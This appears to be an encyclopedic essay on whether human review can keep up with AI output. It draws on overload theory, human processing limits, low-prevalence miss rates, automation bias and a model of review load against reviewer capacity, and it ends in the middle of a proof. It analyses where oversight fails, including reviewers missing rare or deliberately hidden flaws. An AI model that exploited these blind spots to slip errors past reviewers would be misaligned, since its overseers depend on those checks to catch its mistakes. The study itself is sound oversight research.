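# Can human oversight keep up with the volume of AI output? The overload argument of Toffler and Heylighen

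## The overload argument of Toffler and Heylighen

Human oversight of AI means that people judge what an AI system produces or does and have the power to correct or stop it. During training, people compare or grade a model's answers, and their judgments shape how the model later behaves. Before an output takes effect, someone may have to approve it, as when a programmer reads a change to a company's software before it goes live. Afterwards, auditors can check logs and finished work for mistakes. All of this takes human time, and an AI system can write a hundred pages while a person reads one, so it is unclear whether people can keep up.

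Human reviewers can fall behind AI output in two ways. The first is a throughput gap, where reviewers could judge each item but don't have time for all of them. Suppose a programmer can properly review twenty code changes a day, and a set of AI agents (programs that carry out long tasks largely on their own) submits two hundred. At the end of the day, a hundred and eighty are still waiting. The second is a competence gap, where reviewers can't reliably judge an item even with ample time. Suppose one of the changes contains a new encryption scheme, and the programmer has never studied cryptography. She can spend a week reading every line and confirm that messages decrypt correctly, and she still won't know whether an attacker could break the scheme. Nine more programmers like her would clear the backlog, but they couldn't judge the encryption scheme either.

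The worry that technology produces more than people can keep track of is older than today's AI systems. Alvin Toffler, an American writer on social change, described it in his 1970 best-seller *Future Shock*. Francis Heylighen, a systems theorist at the Free University of Brussels, turned it into a step-by-step argument in *Complexity and Information Overload in Society* (2002). Neither man was writing about people who check AI output, so judging how much of the argument applies to that task takes some care.

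### Fuller's efficiency and Toffler's overload

The argument starts from an idea of Buckminster Fuller, the American inventor and designer, who in 1938 coined the word ephemeralization for technology's tendency to do ever more with ever less time, effort and material. In a text on the Buckminster Fuller Institute's *Dymaxion House Ford Museum* page, Fuller wrote that he wanted enough performance per erg of energy, pound of material and second of time to give everyone alive a high standard of living. Carrier's *Artifacts of Buckminster Fuller* gives the example of telephone calls between America and Europe, which once needed 175,000 tons of copper cable, until a single satellite weighing a quarter of a ton did the job better. Fuller welcomed this trend and, according to Invention & Technology's *Who Was Buckminster Fuller, Anyway?*, took it as an answer to Thomas Malthus, who had predicted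 permanent scarcity. Fuller was counting the resources needed to make things, whereas Toffler and Heylighen worried about the effort needed to keep track of them.

Toffler used the term "future shock" for a person's response to more change and novelty than they can adapt to. He thought it could affect the senses, thinking or decision-making. His account of thinking is the most relevant to oversight. He reasoned that people must predict the results of their actions fairly well to act rationally. When their surroundings change quickly and irregularly, their predictions get worse, and they must take in far more information, and faster, to make them accurate enough again. But people can only take in so much. Past that limit they are in a state of information overload, in which they face more relevant information than they can process.

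Toffler illustrated the limit with a worker in a factory that makes children's blocks. The worker has to press a button whenever a red block comes past on the conveyor belt. At a reasonable speed he is nearly perfect, but if the belt speeds up enough, he falters, misses blocks, gets irritable and eventually gives up. If the task is harder, so that he must press only when a yellow block comes before two reds and a green, or must choose among several buttons depending on the pattern, his accuracy falls even more sharply as the belt speeds up. Toffler reported that laboratory experiments of this kind gave the same result whatever the task: "there is a speed above which it cannot be performed."

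The conveyor belt story illustrates a throughput gap well, but only that. If the belt slowed down, the worker could manage even the hardest patterns, because he can see the color of every block.

Making decisions is also a strain, which Toffler called decision stress. He separated programmed decisions, which are routine and take little thought (a commuter boards the 8:05, as he does every morning), from non-programmed ones, which are new and have to be thought through (the same commuter wonders whether to take a new job). Habits save mental capacity, but novelty breaks them and pushes people toward non-programmed decisions, just when the faster pace of life demands quicker answers. Having more options slows them down further. This is probably the most useful idea in the book for anyone who reviews things for a living, because it means that the number of items is a poor measure of the work: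 two hundred unfamiliar code changes take much more thought than two hundred routine ones.

Toffler cites experiments to show that people can process information only so fast, but he relies on analogy to argue that whole populations already suffer from overload. He compares modern life with combat, tornadoes and culture shock, citing a soldier in Burma who fell asleep under machine-gun fire, and interprets drug use, vandalism and the fashion for astrology as symptoms of the same condition. He admitted that researchers had less direct data on too much stimulation than on too little. Readers can accept that individuals have a limit without accepting his claims about society.

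Later in the book, Toffler turned from overloaded people to unsupervised technology. For much of it, he wrote, "no one is in charge." He argued that Western companies chose technologies for profit, while communist governments chose them for growth and national power. Side effects such as those of the pesticide DDT could appear years later, and too often no agency had a clear duty to look for them. The problem he described is a lack of reviewers rather than an overload on existing ones. He proposed that public and private bodies examine major technologies before release and that an ombudsman handle complaints afterwards.

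Toffler returned to overload when he discussed governments, quoting the British social scientist Geoffrey Vickers, who had observed that change keeps accelerating while the speed at which people can respond to it does not. Toffler also reported that computer experts were already working on a personal computer called OLIVER to deal with decision overload. It would make minor decisions for its owner and might one day deduce the owner's values and make larger ones. He asked whether society wanted such machines and who should have access to them, but not how owners would check the machines' decisions.

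### Heylighen's argument, step by step

The connection between Toffler's and Heylighen's texts is thin, though later summaries tend to pair the two men. Heylighen's *Complexity and Information Overload in Society* is a working paper that does not list Toffler among its references. Heylighen dated the draft April 12, 2002 and marked it for submission to *The Information Society*, but his university's catalogue lists it as "submitted" to a different journal, *Technological Forecasting and Social Change*. He made the link to Toffler in a February 1999 page on Principia Cybernetica Web, *Change and Information Overload*, which credits Toffler with a detailed study of accelerating change and its psychological effects and then moves on to information overload. His 2007 text *Accelerating Socio-Technological Evolution* cites Toffler once, only for the pace of change. It reuses his earlier passages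 on efficiency and friction but leaves out the sections on losing control.

The argument of 2002 runs as follows.

1. Competition selects for efficiency. Whoever gets more output from the same input tends to win, whether the contest is over cars, soft drinks or religious converts, and rivals have to follow or disappear. The process feeds itself, because better tools also make it cheaper to invent the next ones.
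2. Efficiency removes friction. Friction, in Heylighen's sense, is any loss, cost or delay that weakens an effect as it passes from one step to the next. A story that neighbors pass on by word of mouth loses most of its details within a few tellings. A forwarded email arrives intact however many people forward it.
3. Effects then travel further, faster and along more branches, including the effects nobody wanted. When dioxin got into Belgian animal feed, an efficient food industry carried it to consumers all over the country, in chicken and eggs, before anyone discovered it.
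4. Prediction and control therefore need more information. People who want to know what will happen to them, or what their own actions will lead to, have to follow more causes over greater distances.
5. Human processing has an upper bound, for which Heylighen relies on psychologists' measurements of memory and attention.
6. So a gap opens, and keeps widening, between what people need to take into account and what they can. They ignore, forget or distort the rest, and some of their decisions go wrong because of it.

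Heylighen's clearest worked case is a computer virus. Each infected machine infects one more every day, so after *t* days there are 2^*t* infected machines, or about a thousand after ten days and about a million after twenty. At around a thousand, he reckons, there are enough cases for a clear diagnosis and the problem is still manageable. At a million, large parts of the network have probably shut down. The ten days between the two are a short but reasonable time to organize a response. If the network is *k* times faster, the count after *t* days becomes 2^(*kt*), so the virus reaches each of these counts in 1/*k* of the time.

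| Speed of the network | A thousand infections | A million infections | Time left to respond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | day 10 | day 20 | 10 days |
| Twice as fast | day 5 | day 10 | 5 days |
| Ten times as fast | day 1 | day 2 | 1 day |

He concludes that with a million infections after two days, any concerted action would appear impossible. The arithmetic is right, but it leaves out that a faster network also delivers the cure faster. Suppose experts need two days to work out a fix, and the original network needs three days to deliver it everywhere. The fix then arrives after five days, with five to spare. On the network that is ten times faster, delivery takes about seven hours, but the experts still need two days and have only one. If a machine could devise the fix and speed up along with the network, the total response time would shrink tenfold, as the time available does, and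 the defenders would be no worse off than before. So the example depends on the human step in the response having a fixed speed. The experts in it fail because they are too late, not because they have too much to read.

Heylighen's stock market example follows the same pattern. In what he calls the "Black Wednesday" collapse of 1987, computer programs sold shares automatically when prices fell, which pushed prices lower and triggered more selling before traders had time to ask what the shares were worth. (The crash was Black Monday, October 19, 1987. Black Wednesday was the day in 1992 when the pound fell out of the European Exchange Rate Mechanism.) He also overstates the damage when he says that shares lost most of their value. The Dow Jones index fell by about 23 percent on Black Monday. He reports that investigators recommended building delays into the programs, which would restore some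 of the friction.

The virus spreads by a simple rule, so anyone who knows the rule can forecast its spread. To illustrate a harder case, Heylighen draws two branching networks side by side. Each begins with a single cause, whose effects have further effects. In the high-friction network, the branches die out after two steps and only a few things change. In the low-friction network, they continue, and the number of effects grows roughly exponentially with the number of steps. If every event had three effects, for example, two steps would produce 12 effects and six steps would produce 1,092. Heylighen notes that reality is more complicated than the drawing because effects can also loop back and change their own causes.

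### More to check, and harder to check

Heylighen treats two claims as one under the heading of overload. The first is that there is more to check, because producing and distributing things has become easy. The second is that each thing is harder to predict, because it has more consequences and they interact. He comes close to separating the two when he observes that lower friction in a single causal chain makes events harder to control but not necessarily harder to predict, whereas in a network it makes prediction harder as well.

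The simpler claim is about volume. Publishing used to take money and effort, which kept most unimportant material from going out. By 2002 anyone could type a message in five minutes and send it to thousands of people, and Heylighen used the journalist David Shenk's phrase "data smog" for the result. Messages had become much easier to send but not to read. AI systems remove even the five minutes of typing, which leads directly to a throughput gap between what they produce and what people can read.

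Complexity is more awkward because it works in two stages. At first it just makes each item slower to judge. A programmer who reviews a one-line change to widely shared code may have to think about every program that uses it. She can do it, but it takes an afternoon instead of a minute, so the problem is still a shortage of time. Beyond some point, more time stops helping. Heylighen compares this to predicting the weather, where forecasters need enormous amounts of detailed data to achieve any reliability at all, because the smallest differences at the start can change the outcome. A reviewer who has to predict a system like that faces a competence gap.

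A competence gap can also arise in a way that Heylighen hardly discusses. Even if the encryption scheme had very few side effects and were isolated from the rest of the software, the programmer would still be unable to judge it, because designing it took knowledge that she lacks. Heylighen is concerned with a world that has become too tangled for people to follow, and he says little about producers who know more than the people checking them, which may be the harder problem for AI.

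He also argues that overloaded people cannot tell what they have missed, because consciously rejecting a piece of information already means processing it. This is true of someone skimming a full inbox in a panic, but not of a careful reviewer, such as an auditor who picks one record in a hundred at random. She knows which records she has not read, and she can use the errors in her sample to estimate how many there are in the rest.

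Parts of this argument can be tested. Heylighen gives figures for rising efficiency. The real price of food fell by 75 percent in half a century, and the speed of long-distance communication rose from about 0.03 bits per second, for a letter on horseback, to billions of bits per second over optical fiber. The upper limit on human processing can also be tested. His claim that people need more information as friction falls is plausible, but he illustrates it without measuring it. He also sums up the gap as one between what individuals can do and what they *perceive* as necessary, and people can be mistaken about what is necessary. His main evidence of harm is a Reuters survey in which two thirds of managers blamed information overload for tension and one third blamed it for ill health. The survey shows how managers felt, but supporting the argument would require evidence of how many bad decisions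 they made.

Heylighen's premise about competition assumes that other things are equal, and he and Toffler disagree on this point. Heylighen treats the drive toward efficiency as something people cannot stop and can only adapt to. His companion paper proposes remedies that range from machine filtering to charging senders for attention. Toffler thought that governments could and should decide which technologies to release, and how fast. If a law made companies pay for the harm done by unchecked output, the most efficient producer would no longer automatically win, which would somewhat weaken the first step of the argument.

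People can keep control even as the gap widens. If nothing can take effect until a person has approved it, the surplus waits in a queue, and people lose speed but not control. In discussing productivity, Heylighen mentions the principle that when a process depends on one scarce resource, making the other parts more efficient does not increase total output. People lose control when they get tired of the queue and start approving things without reading them.

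### From one person's limit to a society's

The list above leaves out the argument's weakest step, the one from the individual to society. All six listed steps lead to an individual who cannot keep up, but Heylighen expects society as a whole to suffer instability, problems that snowball out of control and disappointing economic growth. He gives little argument for this step. In the introduction to the companion paper, he just states that society's institutions cannot cope with all the changes and decisions they face. Toffler made the same jump when he wrote that social rationality presupposes individual rationality.

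A limit on what one person can handle doesn't imply a limit on what a society can handle, because a society can add people and divide the work. If one programmer can read twenty code changes a day, a thousand programmers can read twenty thousand. To get from the personal limit to a collective one, Heylighen would have to show either that the load grows faster than the number of competent people available to handle it, or that the work is hard to divide because the danger lies in how the pieces interact and each person sees only one piece. He shows neither. It is easier to believe that the load will outgrow the supply of people for AI output than it was for the email and faxes of 2002, since a company can start another thousand copies of a model in an afternoon but can't train another thousand reviewers in a year. But that claim needs evidence about AI and labor markets, which the general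 theory of friction doesn't supply.

The best objections to the jump come from Heylighen (2007) himself, who points out in *The Global Superorganism* that lower friction helps corrections as well as errors. In a well-functioning market, a shortage raises prices and higher prices bring out more supply, and this happens sooner when information and goods move easily. Small deviations therefore get a response before they grow. Low friction is dangerous when a process feeds on itself, as in a stock market panic. He expects such dangers to create pressure for new controls, much as white blood cells evolved to deal with microbes that the circulation of blood had helped spread, provided that society survives any short-term catastrophes first.

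Heylighen also argues that delegation can let the load on the people at the top grow much more slowly than the activity underneath them. A hospital's managers need to tell the cleaners which rooms to clean and to what standard, and then check whether the rooms are clean, but they do not need to know how the cleaners clean them. Heylighen generalizes this with a law from the cyberneticist W. Ross Ashby. Under this law, a controller that tried to oversee everything its subsystems do would have to be at least as complex as all of them combined. Nobody can manage that, so sensible controllers check results, leave the methods alone, and step in only when a subsystem proves unable to make the right decisions.

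This weakens the 2002 paper's argument considerably, but only partly answers it for AI. The hospital arrangement works because a manager can see that a floor is clean. Many results of AI work are as easy to check, since a program either runs or crashes. But the encryption scheme appears to work perfectly until somebody breaks it, and checking the result is no easier than checking the method. Delegation does nothing for such a competence gap. It helps a good deal with a throughput gap because each item takes less time to check, though someone still has to check every item, and there may be ten times as many next year.

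Whether societies become overloaded in the way people do is still an open question. In the 2024 article *Protect our environment from information overload*, Hołyst, Mayr and colleagues distinguish overload in individuals, groups and whole societies, and warn that large systems can behave very differently from their parts. They suggest that a single closed system may become overloaded gradually, while systems that depend on one another may do so abruptly. Their example is the 2003 Italian blackout, in which small power failures triggered larger ones and cut off internet access. This disabled the communication system for monitoring the power supply, and more of the power grid then failed. They write that researchers still have to develop ways to measure overload that spans several levels at once.

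## How much one person can check

Heylighen's argument depends on a limit to human information processing, which psychologists have tried to measure since the early 1950s. Their unit is the bit, the information a person needs to choose between two equally likely options. Choosing among four options takes two bits, and choosing among eight takes three, so someone who picks the right one of 64 options every second processes six bits per second.

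### Measuring the limit

In 1952 the psychologist W. E. Hick ran an experiment with ten small lamps and ten keys. When a lamp lit up, the subject pressed the matching key as fast as possible. Hick varied the number of lamps in use from two to ten and found that the reaction time *t* followed a simple rule:

*t* = *b* log(*n* + 1)

Here *n* is the number of equally likely lamps and *b* is a constant. Each doubling of the number of lamps adds roughly the same delay, as if the subject worked through the choice at a steady number of bits per second. Taylor (1971), in *A Revised Approach to the Problem of Information Overload*, a review for Canada's Department of Communications, put the rate in Hick's and several similar experiments at about 6 bits per second. Other experimenters got between 12 and 24, up to four times as high, although the rate is supposed to be constant. Much of the difference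 came from the task. People were faster when they could easily tell the signals apart, when the response was natural, and when they had practiced.

More recent estimates have not narrowed it. Zheng and Meister (2024), in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, collected measurements from laboratories, memory contests and computer games, and concluded that human behavior runs at about 10 bits per second. For example, an expert typist produces ten characters a second, and English is so predictable that each character carries only about one bit, which gives 10 bits per second. In another example, a champion looked at a scrambled Rubik's cube for 5.5 seconds and then solved it blindfolded. The cube has about 2^65 possible arrangements, so he took in 65 bits at about 12 bits per second. Their estimates range from about 5 bits per second for memorizing binary digits to as high as 50 for recognizing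 objects, with reading English between 28 and 45.

*More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026) explains that these figures count only what changes the outcome of the task, so they include which key a typist hits but not how hard. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) calls the figure of 10 contested and lists higher ones, including about 39 bits per second for speech across 17 languages. Still, the difference between 6 and 50 bits per second is tiny compared with the roughly one billion that Zheng and Meister estimate the senses take in.

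The psychologist George Miller described a different kind of limit in 1956. He reviewed experiments in which people had to identify a single tone, taste or position on a line with nothing to compare it to. They could tell apart about six pitches, five levels of loudness or four strengths of salt solution before they began to confuse them. The average across all the experiments was 2.6 bits, or between six and seven categories. Time pressure explains little of this limit, because people could take as long as they liked to answer. In one set of experiments, letting them look at a shape for five seconds instead of a fortieth of a second raised their capacity for judging its area from 2.6 bits to 2.7.

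This looks more like a small competence gap than a throughput gap, since extra time barely helps. A comparison does help, because people are much better at saying which of two tones is higher than at naming a tone on its own. They also do better when items vary in several ways at once. Listeners could identify about 150 different sounds when the sounds varied in six features. A reviewer who grades an answer from one to ten with nothing to compare it to is therefore doing the kind of task people do badly.

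### What happens past the limit

James G. Miller, another American psychologist, wanted to know what happens when input keeps rising after a person has reached capacity. In the early 1960s he built a machine that projected film onto a glass screen with eight vertical slots. Arrows appeared in the slots, each pointing in one of eight directions, and the subject had to press the matching button in the set for that slot. Miller could run the film at one to 24 frames a second, which let him raise the input rate step by step and measure the output. He hypothesized that output at first keeps pace with input, then levels off at capacity, and finally falls toward zero. He thought the same curve held for nerve cells, individuals, groups and whole societies.

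Miller also described how people cope as they approach the limit. They skip items (omission), leave them for later (queuing) or attend to only some kinds (filtering), and they may give up if nothing else works. In his view, these habits make output decline gradually instead of collapsing.

The evidence that people's output levels off as input speeds up is stronger than the evidence that it falls. In a 1957 experiment that flashed numerals on a screen at increasing speed, errors mounted, and the rate of correct information first flattened and then dropped. Miller attributed the drop to confusion as people tried to keep pace, but Taylor found the reason unclear. In *Information input overload, does it exist?*, Bergström (1995) gave students simple mathematical problems with less and less time for each. They became confused at a critical speed, but afterwards their output rose slowly, which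 he took as a sign that it levels off. He tested only seven individuals and five groups, so this is weak evidence.

The answer probably depends on whether people are free to skip items. Miller's subjects couldn't pause the film. The programmer with two hundred code changes to review and time for twenty can leave the rest in the queue and still review twenty. If her manager insists that she clear all two hundred, each change gets a tenth of the time it needs. She might then do fewer than twenty real reviews, perhaps none, because she may not find anything in so little time. Something like this happened at the American Stock Exchange in 1959, when orders suddenly quadrupled and processing broke down.

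### Bits are a poor measure of judgment

George Miller himself gave the best reason to distrust the bit as a measure of mental work. After one hearing, people can repeat back about nine binary digits, or about five short words drawn at random from a list of a thousand. A binary digit carries one bit and each of those words about ten, so the same people hold about nine bits of digits but fifty bits of words. Memory therefore has no fixed capacity in bits. Its capacity is roughly constant when counted in familiar units, which Miller called chunks.

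People can also learn bigger chunks. The experimenter Sidney Smith drilled himself to rename each group of five binary digits as a number from 0 to 31, and could then repeat about forty binary digits in a row. Chess players form similar chunks without trying. In 1973 William Chase and Herbert Simon showed players a position from a real game for a few seconds and asked them to rebuild it. A master did far better than a beginner, but most of the advantage disappeared when the pieces were placed at random, because the master no longer saw familiar patterns.

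Taylor gathered evidence that practice also changes the apparent speed limit. In a 1959 experiment, people responded more slowly to four lights than to two, but with enough practice the difference vanished. If extra options take no extra time, the rate in bits per second has no upper bound, and the psychologist Donald Laming suggested that capacity in such cases may be infinite. He objected to the comparison with a telephone line. In information theory, capacity is the rate a channel can reach with the best possible coding, which may require very long messages and long delays. A person who has to respond to each light before the next one appears has no chance to recode anything, so her failure doesn't show that she has exceeded her capacity in that sense.

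Taylor's own objection was that people look for the information their plans require, rather than passively relaying whatever reaches them. His example is a man walking downstairs while lost in thought, who needs to notice only where the steps get narrower or turn a corner. The amount of detail in the staircase is a poor measure of how hard it is to walk down. Similarly, a code reviewer who knows the software recognizes forty lines as "the usual login check" and looks for the two places where login checks tend to go wrong, while a newcomer reads all forty lines.

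Premises that assume a fixed limit therefore need some loosening. A person can deal with only so many unfamiliar things in an hour, but training raises that number, at least within the subject she has trained in. A trained programmer would presumably lose some of this advantage if an AI system wrote correct code in a style that no human programmer uses, much as the chess master did when the pieces were scattered.

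The figure of 10 bits per second is also little help in judging oversight for a simpler reason. A verdict of "approve" or "reject" carries at most one bit, so a reviewer who takes an hour to reach it works at least 36,000 times more slowly than Zheng and Meister's estimate, even though she spends that hour tracing consequences, running tests and remembering what the rest of the program does.

### The crisis that never came

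Some critics reject the overload thesis on historical grounds. The information scientists David Bawden and Lyn Robinson point out that complaints about too much to read are very old. Ecclesiastes complained that there was no end to the making of books, and Leibniz complained about their "horrible mass" in 1680. In 1969 a committee of American engineers estimated that city dwellers took in about 300 bits a minute, against a human maximum of about 1,500, and called the closeness of the two figures startling. Toffler expected people to break down mentally under the strain, but no mass breakdown has occurred, even though the amount of information within anyone's reach has grown enormously since then.

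This is a good objection to Toffler's diagnosis of society, but it is weaker when applied to checking, because people coped with the flood of information mostly by ignoring it. They relied on indexes, reviews and search engines to choose for them, and a reader loses very little by never opening most of the books in a library. A reviewer who must approve every item can't use omission and filtering in the same way. If she approves a code change unread, she may feel calm, but she hasn't checked it. The historical record therefore gives some reassurance about people's mental health, but almost none about the quality of their approvals.

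### Missing errors with time to spare

People usually fail at checking long before they reach the limit of their processing speed. In the 1940s Norman Mackworth, a psychologist studying the problems of wartime radar operators, had people watch a pointer move around a blank dial in regular steps and report when it occasionally took a double step. Their performance declined within the first half hour, an effect psychologists call the vigilance decrement. Overload can't explain the decline, because the task involved hardly any information and, if anything, gave the watchers too little to do.

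Mackworth's signals disappeared in a moment, whereas a document stays on the screen until the reader has finished with it. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* makes the same distinction between the older vigilance experiments and radiologists' work. Because the document stays visible, a reviewer won't miss something by blinking, but her mind can still wander. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) had 60 people search for targets that were present either 10 or 50 percent of the time. They attribute most misses of the rare targets to wandering attention.

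Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it adequately. Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick demonstrated it in 1999 with a simulated flight task. Some participants had a very reliable but imperfect computer that monitored the instruments and recommended actions. They missed events that the computer failed to point out, and followed bad recommendations when their instruments, which were always right, showed something else. People without the computer did the monitoring better. Relying on a good machine is reasonable up to a point, since it saves effort and usually gives the right answer, but not for someone whose task is to find the machine's mistakes.

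The third problem is that people miss rare things more often than common ones. In 2005 Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues had people look for a target in cluttered pictures, somewhat as airport staff look for weapons in X-rays of luggage. People missed 7 percent of the targets when half the pictures contained one, and 30 percent when one picture in a hundred did. Wolfe attributed this to people learning to stop searching sooner after a long run of pictures without a target.

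Fleck and Mitroff (2007), in *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search*, suspected a more trivial cause, that people might have seen the target but already pressed the "nothing there" key out of habit. They asked twenty young adults to search for tools among other objects, and let half of them correct their previous answer. In this experiment, at least, the corrections removed most of the effect.

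That explanation fits a task with responses every few seconds better than it fits a radiologist who studies a scan for a minute. In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) describe how, over nine months, they slipped 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into the normal work of a hospital's screening service, where only about 1 percent of cases then showed cancer. The service's fourteen radiologists missed 30 percent of the inserted cancers. When six of them later read the same hundred cases in a laboratory session, where half of them showed cancer, they missed 12 percent.

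| Experiment | Misses at 50% prevalence | Misses at 10% | Misses at 1–2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wolfe and colleagues, 2005 | 7% | 16% | 30% |
| Fleck and Mitroff, no corrections | 10% | 19% | 31% |
| Fleck and Mitroff, corrections allowed | 4% | 10% | 10% |
| Evans and colleagues, radiologists | 12% | not tested | 30% |

The radiologists missed fifteen cancers in the clinic. All six laboratory readers found the same seven of these, so lack of skill can't explain why the radiologists missed them. There is also little sign that the radiologists ran out of time, though the clinic and the laboratory differed in more than how common cancer was. A reviewer may therefore have the time and skill to catch an error and still miss it, so closing the throughput and competence gaps would not by itself make her reliable.

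Some studies don't find the effect. A 2003 laboratory study of radiologists found no significant change in their accuracy. *Visual Search of Experts in Medical Image Reading* found no rise in misses, even among novices, possibly because the task was easy. Feedback also seems to matter. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) assembled 62 comparisons from 29 publications. It describes earlier experiments in which the effect appeared only when people were told after each answer whether they were right. In some sorting tasks without feedback, people instead began to count more things as targets. But feedback can't be essential, because Fleck and Mitroff gave none and misses still tripled.

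Reviewers of AI output get only indirect feedback. Nobody tells them after each approval whether it was correct, but every approved change that breaks nothing is slight evidence that a less careful check would have been enough.

### Why better AI can be harder to check

If these results carry over to AI output, reviewers will miss a larger share of the errors as systems become more accurate. Suppose a reviewer reads 10,000 outputs and misses errors at the rates Wolfe measured.

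| Share of outputs with an error | Errors present | Errors caught | Errors missed | Outputs read per error caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5,000 | 4,650 | 350 | 2 |
| 10% | 1,000 | 840 | 160 | 12 |
| 1% | 100 | 70 | 30 | 143 |

The best system is still safer per output than the worst, since 30 errors get through instead of 350. But the reviewer catches a smaller share of its errors, 70 percent compared with 93 percent for the worst system, and she has to read 143 outputs for each one she finds. The safety advantage can also disappear if people respond to better AI by using more of it. Cutting the error rate from 10 percent to 1 percent reduces the number of missed errors by a factor of just over five, so a company that then produces six times as much output lets more errors through than before. Automation bias also tends to increase the number of missed errors, because people have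 good reason to trust a system that is nearly always right.

An unusual kind of error may slip through even when errors are common. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes data from a phone game in which players screen luggage for 78 forbidden items. Players spotted 92 percent of the items that turned up more than 1 percent of the time, but only 27 percent of those that turned up less than 0.15 percent of the time. A reviewer who catches wrong dates in AI reports every day might likewise miss a deliberately hidden flaw of a kind she has never seen.

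Researchers have had trouble fixing this. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) lists measures that failed to reduce the effect, including showing people which parts of the picture they hadn't looked at yet and recording them on video. A second reader helped in one study but not in another. Becker and colleagues propose planting known targets among the real cases and telling people afterwards whether they found them. Airports already do something similar by projecting images of weapons into X-rays of ordinary bags. In an experiment with 102 students who searched for a letter T among Ls, planted targets reliably improved detection of the real ones. When the students had to look for two different letters, however, detection improved mostly for the letter that the researchers planted more often.

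A company could plant known mistakes in AI output in the same way, and it would also learn how often its reviewers catch them. But it could only plant the kinds of mistakes somebody had already thought of, so this would do little about the hidden flaw.

### Experiments on people checking AI

The most direct evidence comes from experiments that plant errors in AI output and count how many of them reviewers catch. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) cites a 2025 experiment by Biro and colleagues in which physicians reviewed AI-drafted messages to patients. The physicians caught only about a quarter to a third of the planted errors, and did about equally badly with factual mistakes and omissions. The result is worrying because they were working within their own profession. But it doesn't show how many errors they would have caught in a colleague's draft, so it is hard to say how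 much of the problem is automation bias.

In *EduPanel* (2026), experts saw an AI system's ratings of teaching videos, some of them deliberately wrong, and said how far they agreed. They caught 44 percent of the planted errors and wrongly objected to 10 percent of the correct ratings. They missed the other errors even though about a quarter of the individual ratings concerned planted errors, far more than in the output of a good AI system. But the experts weren't especially gullible. They revised their own ratings only 21 percent of the time when the AI was wrong, and 17 percent when it was right. Many noticed that something was off and didn't change their own judgment, which suggests that people can fail to object to a machine's answer without being persuaded by it.

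The false alarms matter more as errors get rarer. Suppose reviewers kept the same rates with a system that makes one error in a hundred outputs. Among 10,000 outputs, they would catch 44 of the 100 errors and wrongly object to 990 of the 9,900 correct ones. Only about 4 percent of their objections would be justified. Whoever handled the objections would soon stop taking them seriously.

Whether adding reviewers helps depends on how they combine their verdicts. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026) studied people who label images to produce training data for AI systems. These labelers were more likely to miss targets as targets became rarer, and in one of the studies individuals missed over half when 10 percent of images contained one. Pooling several people's judgments reduced errors in most conditions, but it did not reduce misses at 10 percent prevalence.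 A majority vote can increase misses when each reviewer misses more than half of the errors. If seven reviewers each independently miss 55 percent, the group misses 61 percent.

If an item went back whenever at least one of the seven reviewers objected, the misses would fall to under 2 percent on the same assumptions. But if each reviewer also objected to one sound item in ten, about half of the sound items would go back too, and someone would have to check them again.

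## When output exceeds review capacity

When one reviewer can't keep up, the obvious remedy is to hire another. In *Flow-by-Flow*, a theoretical paper about institutions such as patent offices, courts and scientific journals, Naito (2026) works out how long this can work if the material to review keeps growing.

### Load, capacity and coverage

Naito compares two amounts of time. The review load is the number of outputs that need checking in a period, *V*, multiplied by the reviewer time each one needs, *L*. The review capacity, *C*, is the reviewer time available in the same period. Reviewers can check everything properly only if

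*V* × *L* ≤ *C*

Capacity divided by load, *C*/(*VL*), is the coverage. When it falls below one, reviewers have to skip some outputs or skim them.

Suppose six programmers can each spend two hours a day reviewing code, for a team capacity of 12 hours. AI agents submit 30 changes a day and each takes half an hour to review, so the load is 15 hours and coverage is 0.8. The team can review 24 changes properly and skip six, or spend 24 minutes on each of the 30. If the agents double their output to 60 changes, coverage drops to 0.4, and the team must skip 36 changes or spend 12 minutes on each of the 60.

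Let *p* be the probability that an output contains an error, and *d* the share of errors that reviewers detect. Reviewers then catch *Vpd* errors and miss *Vp*(1 − *d*). Lower coverage reduces *d* because reviewers can't detect errors in changes they don't read. The next table covers a hundred working days for the team, assuming that one change in ten contains an error, that a proper review catches 80 percent of errors, and that the team skips whatever it has no time to review.

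| Changes per day | Coverage | Errors present | Errors caught | Errors missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 | 1.0 | 240 | 192 | 48 |
| 30 | 0.8 | 300 | 192 | 108 |
| 60 | 0.4 | 600 | 192 | 408 |

The team catches 192 errors every time, because it always reviews 24 changes a day. A manager who judges the process by the errors it finds will notice nothing, even when more than eight times as many get through. Naito argues more generally that institutions can respond only to the errors they observe. The manager can at least count the changes the team skips, but if the team skims them instead, the records will show 60 completed reviews.

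Some evidence suggests that people review worse when they have less time. Naito cites a 2017 study of patent examiners by Michael Frakes and Melissa Wasserman. After promotions that cut their hours per application, examiners searched less and granted more patents, and the patents they granted were less valid on average. Promotion presumably didn't make them less skilled, so this looks like a throughput gap.

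A more accurate AI system reduces *p*, but more errors still get through if *V* rises faster than *p* falls.

The time per output, *L*, is harder to estimate. Naito divides it into identifying the kind of statement, judging whether it is right, and acting on that judgment, for instance by writing a reasoned rejection. He expects better AI to reduce mainly the time spent judging, partly because reviewers who rarely find errors look less carefully. He also suspects that *L* is growing, because reviewers who don't know where a text came from have less information to judge it by, but nobody has measured this. *L* could equally be shrinking in software, where an agent can supply tests and a summary with each change.

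### Why more reviewers may only buy time

Naito's main result, Proposition 1, is that a load growing by a fixed percentage each year eventually exceeds a capacity growing by a fixed amount each year, no matter how much spare capacity an institution has at the start. Capacity grows this way when the institution hires the same number of people every year.

The proof is short. Let *g* be the yearly growth rate of the load, *a* the capacity added each year as a fraction of the original capacity, and *s* the coverage at the start, which is above one. Load catches up with capacity after *t* years, when

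(1 + *g*)^*t* = *s*(1 + *at*)

Taking logarithms of both sides gives

*t* ln(1 + *g*) = ln *s* + ln(1 + *at*)

The left side is a straight line that rises from zero. The right side starts higher, at ln *s*, but it is a logarithm, so it rises more and more slowly. The line must eventually cross the curve and stay above it.

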